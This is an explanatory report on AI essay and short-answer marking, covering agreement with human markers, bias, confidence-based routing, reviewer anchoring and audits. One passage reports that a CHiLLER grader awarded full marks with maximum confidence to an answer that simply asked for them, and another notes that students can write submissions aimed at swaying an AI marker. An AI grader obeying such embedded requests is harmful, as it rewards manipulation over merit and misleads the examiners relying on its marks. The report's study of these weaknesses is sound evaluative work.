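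In grade 9, the best model's total was 2.7 points out of 27 away from the average of the two human markers, and in grade 12 the best model was 3.4 points away. GPT-4.1 was 5.0 points away, mainly because it gave 4.7 points too many on average, and stricter instructions lowered that only to 4.3.

Karjus and colleagues also report that the AI's total fell within the range of the human scores 46–68% of the time in grade 9 and 36–55% in grade 12, depending on the model. They define the range generously, adding up the lower human score on each criterion to get the bottom and the higher one to get the top. If one marker gives a point more on five criteria and the other gives a point more on the remaining four, their totals differ by one point, but the range is nine points wide. Even by this measure, the AI's totals often fell outside the range, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that they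 always stayed within it.

The study better supports using AI on parts of the rubric. Older statistical programs, trained on the human scores, did better than the language models on punctuation, spelling and formatting, though they had a small advantage because they could give fractions of a point. The language models needed no such training and could also score the argument. The researchers used simple prompts and did not refine them, and the models are now old, so current models might do better.

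### Tests of newer models

Rangel and Davalos also tested four of Anthropic's models in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734. Both scores are about the same as the agreement between two human markers and above the usual threshold of 0.70. The best open-weight model reached 0.61 on the same essays.

This is the best sign so far that the earlier results understate what AI can do. But there were only 50 essays, so the true figure for Fable could plausibly be between 0.59 and 0.85. The essays are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Scoring a school essay from 1 to 6 is also easier than marking a university essay on a 100-point scale. A department that uses open-weight models cannot assume that an upgrade will help, because GLM-5.3 scored 0.50 and its predecessor scored 0.60.

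### Why the results differ

How closely AI marks match human marks depends heavily on the type of question. *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models* (Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 marked 1,710 short answers by school students. Its kappa with human markers was 0.70, compared with 0.75 between human markers. In another test, GPT-4 marked master's essays in political science. Its average grade was close to the human average, but it gave the same grade as human markers at most 35% of the time, with a kappa of no more than 0.18. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on university essays. Corsi and colleagues cite it as finding that agreement with instructors was not clearly better than chance.

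*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 among others, reports that agreement drops for short answers of middling quality. This is probably because complete and blank answers are easy to judge, while a vague answer may or may not contain the required point. Essay marking instead fails at the top and bottom of the scale.

Findings on whether rubrics improve AI marking seem to conflict. *Can ChatGPT Replace the Teacher in Assessment?* concludes that detailed rubrics help, and Fredrick Eneye and colleagues cite a study in which rubrics written for each question made ChatGPT less generous. In the OPRAISE tests, however, the full rubric helped none of the models and raised Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. The results probably differ because the rubrics contain different things. A rubric for one question can list the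 facts that earn marks, while a university's general rubric may separate a 68 from a 75 with words like "good" and "excellent". Kay and colleagues suspect that such wording encourages bunching, but they did not test a rewritten rubric.

The effect of language is less clear. In the review of 42 studies, models worked best in English. Yet some models came fairly close to the human markers on essays in Estonian, which has only about 900,000 native speakers. GPT-4.1 did much worse at marking grade 12 essays than grade 9 essays, and language cannot explain the gap because both groups wrote in Estonian. The older students' essays were longer, had to use more sources and needed more abstract arguments.

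The spread of marks also affects the results, because a marker that tends to give marks in the low 60s will look accurate in a class where most students deserve marks in the 60s. Corsi and colleagues found that the AI's average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, but the different mix of marks explained only 0.4 of that. Even for work that human markers had put in the 60s, the AI was 5.4 marks out at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

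The other 2.7 marks must have another explanation, such as the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking. The three universities would need a second person to re-mark a sample of the essays to find out.

### Student groups and AI-written text

An AI marker that responds to vocabulary could disadvantage students writing in a second language, even when their arguments are equally good. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which AI scores varied with the writer's gender, race or first language, especially when the model could correctly infer these from the text. Removing names from essays may not be enough to prevent this. However, New Zealand's AI marker agreed with human markers about as often for Māori students as for others, so a large bias is not inevitable. OPRAISE warns that some groups may lose out, but it bases this on the effects of language and the differences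 between universities. This is a good reason to test for bias, but it does not show that any group received unfair marks.

Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used essays from TOEFL, the English test. According to Rangel and Davalos, an open-weight model fine-tuned on 480 of these essays reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70. A model could reach this high level of overall agreement and still be slightly too harsh on speakers of one language and too generous to speakers of another.

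AI markers may also favour text that AI wrote. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 grade-12 essays from a version of the rubric, then mark them. It gave 19 of them full marks and the other one 26 out of 27. It gave the real students' essays 18.2 on average, while human markers gave them 14.0. These marks suggest favouritism, but no person marked the AI essays, and they may have met the rubric's requirements better. Examiners at Reading, who did not know who had written each answer, also gave AI answers higher marks than most students' work. The Passau study, which had human marks for its AI answers, found no clear sign that GPT-4 favoured them.

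Students can also write submissions designed to influence an AI marker, so good results on ordinary essays do not show that a system is safe to use.

### The case for and against AI marking

Supporters of AI marking can point out that human marking is slow and inconsistent. An AI marker does not get tired, and it usually gives the same essay the same mark each time. GPT-4 marked the 1,710 short answers in about two hours, while people needed 11 hours. Marking all the Estonian grade 9 essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20, and the open-weight models could score 1,000 American essays for $0.12 to $7.20. On short answers, AI agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. Even on the Cambridge essays, the best model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67, within the range earlier studies found between psychology markers.

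But consistency is only valuable if the marks are right. An AI marker that gives every excellent essay a 62 is consistent but harms every excellent student. In the OPRAISE results, work with a First-class mark lost almost 12 marks on average, so a student with a 74 would typically drop to an upper second. Marking the work again with the same model gives the same result, and using a different model often does too. Marking may also become less consistent after a model is updated. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* describes an earlier test in which four models' agreement with human raters fell between two dates, and suggests that changes to the models may have caused this.

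The time saved also depends on the number of students. Each university has to test the AI on its own students' work, ideally with two people marking each script, and for a class of 100 that could take longer than marking the scripts in the usual way. The test is a small part of the total work in a national exam with tens of thousands of short answers to the same question, and AI also marks such answers best.

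The case for using AI to mark short answers in large exams is already good, provided the exam body tests it first. For university essays that count towards a degree, the case against AI marking is stronger on present evidence, because the errors are largest for the best and worst students. The results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 could change that. The next step is to have such models mark several hundred university essays, each also marked independently by two people, and see whether the best essays still lose 12 marks.

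## Choosing how human and AI marks are combined

An AI that is not good enough to mark essays alone may still make marking better or cheaper when people mark too, but much depends on how its marks are used. An AI that gives First-class essays 12 marks too few does serious harm if its mark is final, but much less if a senior examiner uses its marks only to choose which scripts to reread.

### Five arrangements

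Williamson's paper for Ofqual describes the main arrangements and their risks. The table adds an estimate of how long people would spend marking 1,000 answers at three minutes each. One person marking them all would take 50 hours.

| Arrangement | Whose mark counts | People's time | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI checks human marks | The person's, unless a second person changes it | 50 hours, plus second readings | Nobody notices when the person and the AI make the same mistake |
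| A person and the AI mark separately, and a second person settles large gaps | The average of the two, or the second person's | 50 hours, plus second readings | The AI's bias affects every averaged mark |
| AI marks first and a person reviews every mark | The person's | Up to 50 hours | The reviewer accepts the AI's mark too easily |
| AI marks the answers it is confident about and people mark the rest | The AI's or the person's | 15 hours if people mark 30% | Nobody sees the AI's confident errors |
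| AI marks everything and people check a sample | The AI's | 2.5 hours for a 5% sample | Most errors remain |

When AI checks human marks, a response goes to a second person if the two marks differ widely. Boards can also give more training to examiners whose marks often differ widely from the AI's. This saves no marking time, but it covers every script, unlike the seeds that English boards use. Ofqual (2026), whose rules do not allow AI as the only marker, calls it "promising for quality assurance and marker training". Williamson adds that boards should monitor whether the checks flag some groups of students more often than others, for example because the AI reacts to unusual grammar.

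Having a person and an AI mark separately saves time only where two people would otherwise mark each script. Estonia's national essays have two markers, so replacing one with an AI would nearly halve the work, but a university with one marker per essay would save no time.

The size of the gap that triggers a second reading also matters. Suppose a person gives an essay 74 and the AI gives it 62. If the university requires a second reading only for gaps of 15 marks or more, the student gets the average, 68, and misses the First that the human mark alone would have earned. A ten-mark limit would give this essay a second reading but create more work. If gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the average gaps that Corsi and colleagues found in psychology essays suggest that a ten-mark limit would send about one essay in eight to a second person at Cambridge and one in three at Manchester Metropolitan.

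Williamson sees no gain in efficiency when AI marks first and a person reviews every response. Reading each answer properly takes a reviewer about as long as marking it, and a reviewer who reads less carefully may be swayed by the AI's mark. The arrangement is still useful for research because it produces an AI mark and a human judgement for every response.

Checking only a sample saves the most time but needs the strongest evidence beforehand, and specialists disagree on how much would be enough. Suppose 20 of the AI's 1,000 marks are badly wrong. A random check of 50 answers has a 36% chance of missing all 20. If the check finds one, the board has to work out why the AI gave that mark so it can look for similar cases. If nobody can explain the mark, people may have to mark all 1,000 answers again.

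An examination board can also divide the work by criterion. In the Estonian trial, older statistical programs did well on spelling and punctuation, so a program could mark those while people marked the argument. Williamson warns that this can credit the same quality twice. For example, clear sentences might earn marks from the program under "language" and again from the person under "argument".

### When averaging helps

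How much averaging two marks reduces error depends on whether the two markers tend to make the same mistakes. If both markers' errors have the same standard deviation, then:

error of the average = error of one marker × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

Suppose two markers each make errors with a standard deviation of 6 marks. If their errors are independent, the error in their average mark has a standard deviation of 4.2 marks. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the figure is 5.7, hardly better than one marker alone. Averaging ten markers whose errors all correlate at 0.8 would still give 5.4.

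This is why averaging helped so little in Corsi and colleagues' study, where the three models often erred in the same direction. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the markers share. If every model gives scores that are four marks too high, the average will also be four marks too high.

A person and an AI are more likely to make different mistakes, so averaging their marks should help more. But they may still struggle with the same work. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) tested four types of model on essays from a French-language examination. Human raters were in exact agreement 78% of the time on essays that all four types placed at the right level, and 63% of the time on essays that all four got wrong. If people and models also err in the same direction, which these figures don't show, averaging will help least with the essays that are hardest to mark.

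Averaging can make marks worse when one marker is much less accurate than the other. Suppose the human's and the AI's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 6 and 12 marks. The errors in a simple average then have a standard deviation of 6.7 marks, which is worse than the human alone. Giving the human mark 80% of the weight lowers this to 5.4. An examination board can only choose such weights if it has measured both sets of errors, which means having several people mark the same scripts.

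### How confidence-based routing works

Confidence-based routing accepts AI marks that have high confidence scores and sends the remaining responses to a person. To set it up, an institution has to get a confidence score for each mark, check what the scores mean, and choose the minimum score for accepting a mark.

There are three common ways to get a confidence score for an AI mark. Software can prompt the model to state how likely its mark is to be right, have the model mark the same answer several times and count how often it gives the same mark, or read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens for each possible mark.

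Repeated marking multiplies the cost, and token probabilities are often unavailable. Anthropic does not give outside software access to them, and OpenAI switches them off for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4 (Burleigh, 2026, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*).

Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* Seven open-weight models judged whether answers in three public collections met a point in the rubric. The researchers measured the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy. For example, if marks with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points. The average gap was 17 points when the models stated their confidence and about 23 points with either of the other methods.

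Repeated marking did badly because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. They gave the same verdict all five times in about 90% of cases, but their verdicts were right only 69% to 78% of the time on average.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, got a different ranking with one open-weight model. Repeated marking had the smallest average gap, at 3 points, followed by stated confidence at 5 and token probabilities at 10. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Cong's team first corrected the scores using human-marked answers, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used the raw scores.

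This correction is called calibration. One common method, temperature scaling, adjusts all the probabilities with a single number, the temperature. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% to three possible marks. A temperature of 2 changes these to about 69%, 21% and 10%. The most likely mark stays the same, but the model's confidence in it is lower. The institution picks the temperature that brings confidence closest to accuracy on answers that people have already marked.

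The right temperature varies from one set of answers to another. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) calibrated their system, *CHiL(L)Grader*, on three sets. Its confidence was too low on answers from a data-mining course and too high on school science and engineering answers. Calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27 points to 9 for data mining and from 10 to 5 for engineering, but barely changed it for school science.

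Calibration cannot make a confidence score useful if the score is no higher for right marks than for wrong ones. Burleigh tested how well three small models' confidence separated the two, using 2,100 marking decisions from Khan Academy, the online learning platform where Burleigh works. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen right decision had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.86, GPT-5.4 nano 0.76 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only 0.68. The Gemini model gave just three different confidence values across all 2,100 decisions, so its confidence could sort them into only three groups.

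The last step is to set the threshold. The institution decides what error rate it can accept, tries different thresholds on human-marked answers, and picks the lowest one that meets the target. It needs this test because a number that sounds reasonable may not work. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would have sent almost nothing to a person. With an error limit of 10%, the larger models using stated confidence could mark 31% of the school science answers on average, and 17% of the electronics answers, without human review.

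Uncertain cases can also go to a stronger AI model first. In Burleigh's best combination, Claude Haiku passed its less confident decisions to Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement with the human markers was almost as high as when Opus marked everything (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.82), and the cost was 76% lower. However, a second model does not add the independent judgement that a person would.

### What routing has achieved in tests

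In their summary of the *CHiL(L)Grader* results, Raikote and colleagues report that the system automatically scored 35% to 65% of answers with a QWK of at least 0.80. The detailed results are weaker, with the system reaching 0.80 in only two tests, where it automatically scored 35% of the data-mining answers and 45% of the engineering answers. The data-mining result comes from just 46 answers. On school science questions not used in training, QWK ranged from 0.41 to 0.76 after the system had learned from corrections.

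The routing worked well on the data-mining answers. QWK was 0.88 for the answers the system kept and 0.54 for those it would have sent to a teacher. But no teacher took part; the researchers used existing marks in place of a teacher's corrections.

The same group tested a later version on the spring 2025 examination of a master's course in data mining. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2027) describe it in *CHiLLER*, a paper for a conference in February 2027. They replayed the marking of 180 answers and counted a large error whenever the AI's mark was two or more marks away from the teacher's. There were 12 large errors. The table shows how many of them a teacher would have seen at different thresholds:

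| Confidence needed to keep the AI's mark | Answers sent to the teacher | Large errors among them | Exact agreement on the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 12 | 74% |
| 0.45 | 19 | 8 of 12 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 29 | 9 of 12 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 53 | 11 of 12 | 87% |

The researchers had chosen a threshold of 0.50 before the test. With it, the teacher would have marked 29 of the 180 answers (16%) and seen 9 of the 12 large errors (75%). A random selection of 29 answers would have included about two of them. With so few large errors, the true share caught at this threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 95%.

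The 16% figure also leaves out most of the teacher's work. The researchers used the teacher's marks for 796 of the examination's 976 answers to train and calibrate the system. The AI replaced the teacher on only 151 answers, or about 15% of the total. A course with many more students could gain much more if the number of answers needed for training stayed about the same.

Cong and colleagues needed fewer human marks, calibrating on about 460 school science answers and testing on about 4,100. Their best confidence score combined all three methods with the length of the answer and a measure of ambiguity. For the ambiguity measure, the software grouped similar answers and checked whether people had given the answers in each group the same mark. Without routing, 70% of the marks were right. Setting aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest to about 90%.

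In the most demanding recent test, *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026), GPT-6 Astra marked 252 handwritten thermodynamics examinations from ETH Zurich, including equations and diagrams. The model read each student's whole examination and recommended which parts a person should review, such as those with illegible handwriting or two conflicting answers. These recommendations left 62.8% of the marking judgements with the AI. The teaching assistants' totals accounted for 94% of the variation in the AI's totals, and 98% once Kortemeyer removed the flagged parts.

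Part of that increase may come from the method. Some students had more flagged parts than others, so their remaining totals varied partly with the amount of work left, which makes any two markers' totals look more alike. Kortemeyer also warns against reading 62.8% as the share of staff time saved. Someone marking one flagged diagram may have to read the pages around it, and some judgements take much longer than others.

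### What routing saves on 1,000 answers

Routing can produce fewer errors than either the AI or people alone, because each marks the answers they are better at. Suppose an AI marker is confident about 700 of 1,000 answers and gets 93% of those right. People get 88% of all answers right and take three minutes on each:

| | AI alone | People alone | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 700 confident answers | 49 | 84 | 49 |
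| Errors in the other 300 | 101 | 36 | 36 |
| Total errors | 150 | 120 | 85 |
| People's time | None | 50 hours | 15 hours |

These figures assume that people find the 300 uncertain answers no harder than the rest, which is probably too optimistic. In Burleigh's study, three experts had judged each decision, and all three models were less confident when the experts disagreed or had taken longer to decide.

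If people take five minutes on each uncertain answer and get only 80% of them right, they make 60 errors on those answers instead of 36, and routing produces 109 errors in total. That is still fewer than the 120 errors people would make alone, but the advantage shrinks by more than two-thirds. People's time rises from 15 hours to 25.

Calibration takes time as well. Having two people each mark the same 200 of the 1,000 answers to calibrate the system takes 20 hours. About 240 of the remaining 800 answers then go to a person, which takes another 20 hours. The total is 40 hours instead of 50, not counting the time needed to set up the software. With 10,000 answers, the same 20 hours of calibration would bring the total to 265 hours instead of 500. Routing therefore makes much more sense for a large examination than for a single class.

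### What defeats routing

Routing fails when the AI is confident but wrong. Kortemeyer tested an earlier system that converted students' handwriting and diagrams into text before scoring them. It scored the text ten times and accepted examinations whose scores varied little. If the text left out part of a diagram, all ten scores could contain the same error. The system accepted 84% of the examinations, but its scores matched the teaching assistants' hardly better on those than on the full set.

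Students may also be able to make the AI give wrong marks with high confidence. In a test of CHiLLER, a version of the system with too little training on the course gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for them. Raising the confidence threshold cannot catch such an answer, so people would have to check some of the confident marks too.

An AI marker can also be slightly too generous without being uncertain about any particular answer. In the ETH test, which was marked out of 69.5, GPT-6 Astra's totals averaged nearly two points higher than the teaching assistants'. After Kortemeyer removed the flagged parts, the AI was still more than a point too generous. If an examination sent only some answers to people, students whose answers stayed with the AI would gain a slight advantage over those whose answers went to a person. Williamson raises this fairness problem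 for any system in which different markers mark different answers. An examination board can measure the difference by having people mark a random sample of the answers left to the AI, then adjust the AI's marks if necessary.

New questions are another difficulty. In the CHiLLER study, a temperature set on earlier years' examinations made the system overconfident on a new examination for the same course. English examination boards write new questions for every session, so they would have to mark a batch of answers and recalibrate each time before the AI could start. That delay may be acceptable for a question with 50,000 answers, but not for one with 50.

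Routing also depends on people judging the answers they receive better than the AI does. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this on general tasks such as answering factual questions and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and routing uncertain items to people raised this only to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. On the items where the AI was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%.

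The people in that study were online volunteers, and trained examiners should do much better. But as models improve, there may be fewer answers that a person marks more accurately than the model. An examination board should therefore measure its examiners' accuracy on the answers routed to them, which could be much lower than their accuracy on all answers.

Long answers have been harder to divide between AI and human markers than short ones. When at most 10% of the marks accepted from AI could be wrong, the larger models in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study could mark only 3.8% of long chemistry explanations, compared with 31% of short science answers. The models were only slightly less accurate on the chemistry answers, so the main problem was that their confidence did not show which marks were right.

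Those chemistry answers were not essays, and there is some evidence that routing can work for essays. *Beyond the Score* (2025) describes AI markers that give a range of plausible scores when they are uncertain about an essay, which a person then reads. It reports that medium-sized open-weight models were highly accurate and had well-calibrated uncertainty. But the essays came from public research collections, not university courses.

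The AI's tendency to give marks near the middle is a particular problem for routing university essays. In Corsi and colleagues' study, Gemini was so consistent that repeated marking would have made almost every mark look certain, including those that were far too low for First-class work. A department that wants to use AI on such essays now would do better to have it check human marks. A wrong AI mark would then usually lead to an extra reading without changing the student's degree class.

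## Making the human check effective

Sending a script to a second person helps only if that person notices when a mark is wrong. Many rules on AI marking assume that they will. Guides from two British awarding bodies, NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* and a similar one from City & Guilds, tell assessors who use AI to review every submission in full and hold them accountable for the marks. But seeing a mark first can pull a reviewer's own judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer may also accept a mark because it came from an AI.

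### The Greek experiment

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested both effects on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a list of which were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while the others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked for their own. They measured the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair one, which was 3 if the teacher left the 5 unchanged.

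| Mark shown | Average gap if "a colleague's" | Average gap if "an AI's" | Adjusted effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 (harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 larger |
| 5 instead of 2 (lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 | 0.11 smaller |

The AI label is widely reported to have made the gap 22% larger for harsh marks. This figure comes from the adjusted effect of 0.30, which allows for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, county and age. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no clear difference, but it could plausibly have made the gap anywhere from 0.63 smaller to 0.41 larger.

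The error that remained under both labels matters more than the difference between them. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they ended up 1.38 marks from the fair one on average, nearly half of the original error. Some of this may not be anchoring, because every teacher saw a mark and the experiment can't show what they would have given without one. Still, it suggests that hiding who gave a mark would solve only a small part of the problem.

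Goulas and colleagues think that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence and so trust a harsh AI more than a lenient one. Their evidence is weak. They asked about the marker's ability only after teachers had given their own mark. Teachers also rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. Teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5, so a general distrust of AI marking did not prevent the effect.

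The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that the people promoting AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The paper's conclusion is more cautious because the estimates for some groups overlap.

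### From a short survey to real marking

The median teacher finished the survey in 7.2 minutes, according to Silicon Canals, and a wrong mark harmed no real student. An examiner who is responsible for a result may take more care. But real errors are much harder to spot. The Greek teachers could work out the fair mark by counting correct answers, which nobody can do with a history essay. An examiner on the hundredth script of the day is also tired, and may see little reason to look closely at the next one if most of the AI's marks have been right so far. The experiment is good evidence that teachers can leave even an obvious error partly uncorrected, but it does not show how many errors examiners would miss in practice.

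Records of real use show how often teachers change what an AI produces, but not how often they should. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,349 AI-written comments on short answers, some from controlled studies and some from ordinary classes. The 117 teachers sent 78% of the comments unchanged. About half of the teachers never changed any, while about a tenth changed roughly two-thirds or more of theirs.

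These were comments, not marks, and the teachers had already told the software whether each answer was correct. A teacher might have left a comment unchanged because they read it carefully and found it good, or because they barely read it and missed its faults. A low rate of changes therefore doesn't prove careless checking, and a university can't show that its reviewers are careful by counting their changes.

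Two registered trials could provide better evidence about marks. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) planned to have 1,500 teachers mark short pieces of work with no AI mark, with an AI mark, or with an AI mark and a one-sentence reason for it. The first group would show how teachers mark without an AI mark to anchor on. Some of the AI marks are deliberately wrong, so the trial can also test whether reasons help teachers tell correct AI marks from wrong ones.

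*Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) describes a planned trial in which 3,000 teachers would mark handwritten work under different student names. Some of the teachers would have help from an AI assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Neither trial's registry entry includes results, and in August 2026 Monash Business School still listed research on AI and teachers' biases among its future projects.

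### People and AI in other fields

Research on how people make decisions with AI goes back further in other fields than in education. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experimental studies published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was more accurate than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

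If marking follows the same pattern, human review is most useful for university essays, which people probably still mark better than AI. Reviewers could make the marks worse on short answers that an AI marks more accurately than people do. In nearly all the studies, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the results are weak evidence about how well it works for people and AI to mark different scripts. Most of the studies also tested older kinds of AI.

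People can rely on AI too little as well as too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which seeing AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information when the two were related. An examiner could similarly be wrong to treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation of a mark.

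Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually better to give each case either to a person or to the AI than to a person assisted by the AI. Professional expertise may not be enough to avoid the errors. DHInsights reports experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors seemed no better than lay people at noticing that an AI had classified patients wrongly.

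### Which kinds of hybrid grading the problem affects

Williamson points out that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of the work is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking. A marker has to read the essay to arrive at a mark, but a reviewer who already sees a mark of 62 can skim the essay, find nothing that makes 62 look absurd, and accept the mark.

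Suppose the essay deserves 74. If reviewers corrected only half of the error, roughly as the Greek teachers did, the student would get 68 and miss a First. The university could follow NCFE and City & Guilds and require reviewers to read every essay as closely as a marker would. But that would save no time unless the AI also helped with the written feedback.

This is a serious objection to having AI mark first and a person review every mark, but it does not apply if the person doesn't need to see the AI's mark. When AI checks human marks, the examiner has already finished marking. In confidence-based routing, the examiner can mark the uncertain answers without seeing the AI's marks. A second reader settling a disagreement between 74 and 62 can also mark the essay without seeing either number, which removes the temptation to choose something in between. The AI's prompt should leave out the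 human mark, because a number there can influence a language model too.

Under routing, no person reads the answers that the AI marks with high confidence. Hiding the AI's marks from human markers can't help with these answers, so an examination board needs another way to find out how many of those marks are wrong.

### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a tool that helps teaching assistants comment on student essays. In early interviews, teaching assistants said they wanted to judge an essay before reading the AI's suggestions, and they worried that checking those suggestions would add to their work. The designers therefore left each comment box empty until the assistant chose to insert something. But the tool still displayed the AI's assessment of the essay on each criterion, so the assistants could see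 it before making their own. A trial with 11 assistants and 354 students compared the tool with a version without AI, so it cannot show whether the empty boxes reduced over-reliance on the AI.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) describes an experiment in which ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones each marked 50 essays alone. They then saw the AI's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own marks.

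Keeping an examiner's marks from before and after seeing the AI's mark shows how far the examiner moves towards the AI. If a senior examiner has also marked some of the essays, a board can see whether the changes were improvements. An examiner who changes a correct 74 to 68 after seeing the AI's 62 needs retraining. A board could go further and let only a second reader, who has seen neither the examiner's mark nor the AI's, change the examiner's first mark.

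This method prevents reviewers from anchoring on the first mark, so it depends less on their willpower than the other methods do. It can make marking more accurate, but a person still has to mark every script in full.

### Planted errors and required reasons

If a university has people review AI marks, it can test the reviewers with planted errors. English examination boards already do something similar with pre-marked scripts called seeds. To plant an error, a board would attach a wrong AI mark to one of these scripts and record whether the reviewer corrects it. It would have to restore the right mark before releasing results.

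Suppose a group of reviewers corrects 30 of 40 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. At 75%, if the AI makes serious errors on 500 scripts, reviewers would leave 125 of them uncorrected. The estimate is only useful if the planted errors resemble the real ones. For university essays, many of the planted errors should be excellent essays marked about 12 points too low. The board should also plant marks that are too high, since the Greek teachers treated the two kinds of error differently, and keep both kinds rare enough that reviewers don't expect them.

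The Greek experiment was a planted-error test, and it shows that such tests can reveal a weakness that nobody would see in ordinary records. It does not show that planting errors makes reviewers more careful. Reviewers might pay more attention if they know that some marks are deliberately wrong, but a board would have to check whether they catch a larger share of the errors.

Another remedy is to require reviewers to justify the mark, for example by naming a passage that supports it. This makes it harder to approve a mark without reading the essay. The requirement should cover every mark, because reviewers who have to explain only changes can save effort by accepting the AI's mark. Even then, a reviewer can look for a passage that supports the AI's mark instead of judging whether the essay deserves it, or copy the AI's explanation.

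There is little direct evidence for this remedy. The trial with one-sentence reasons will test explanations written by the AI, and these could make a wrong mark more persuasive. Writing reasons for every script also takes time, so a board should compare the catch rate with and without the requirement before adopting it widely.

### Random audits

Planted errors measure how well people check, but the board also needs a random audit to estimate how many wrong marks remain. After the normal process has finished, it picks scripts at random, has examiners mark them without seeing the existing marks, and counts the serious errors. It has to define "serious" beforehand, for example as an error of at least ten marks. When the new mark and the existing one differ by that much, a senior examiner should decide which is wrong, since the error may be in the new mark.

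Suppose the audit covers 300 scripts and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate higher than 1% would make a clean audit even less likely, so the 95% upper limit is about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of scripts. The table applies this to an examination with 50,000 scripts, assuming that an auditor needs 20 minutes for each:

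| Scripts audited, with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors that could remain | Auditors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 2,900 | 17 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,500 | 33 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 500 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 hours |

An audit of 300 scripts that finds no serious errors is therefore compatible with up to about 500 students having seriously wrong marks. If the audit finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. These limits hold only if auditors recognise every serious error. If they notice only 75% of them, an audit that finds none limits the true rate to about 1.3%, not 1%.

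A low overall error rate can hide a high rate for one group of scripts. If a tenth of the scripts deserve a First, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 First-class scripts. Even if the check finds no errors in those 30, the upper limit on the error rate for First-class work is still nearly 10%. Because AI markers tend to be least accurate at the extremes, the board should audit extra scripts from the top and bottom of the AI's range and report those results separately.

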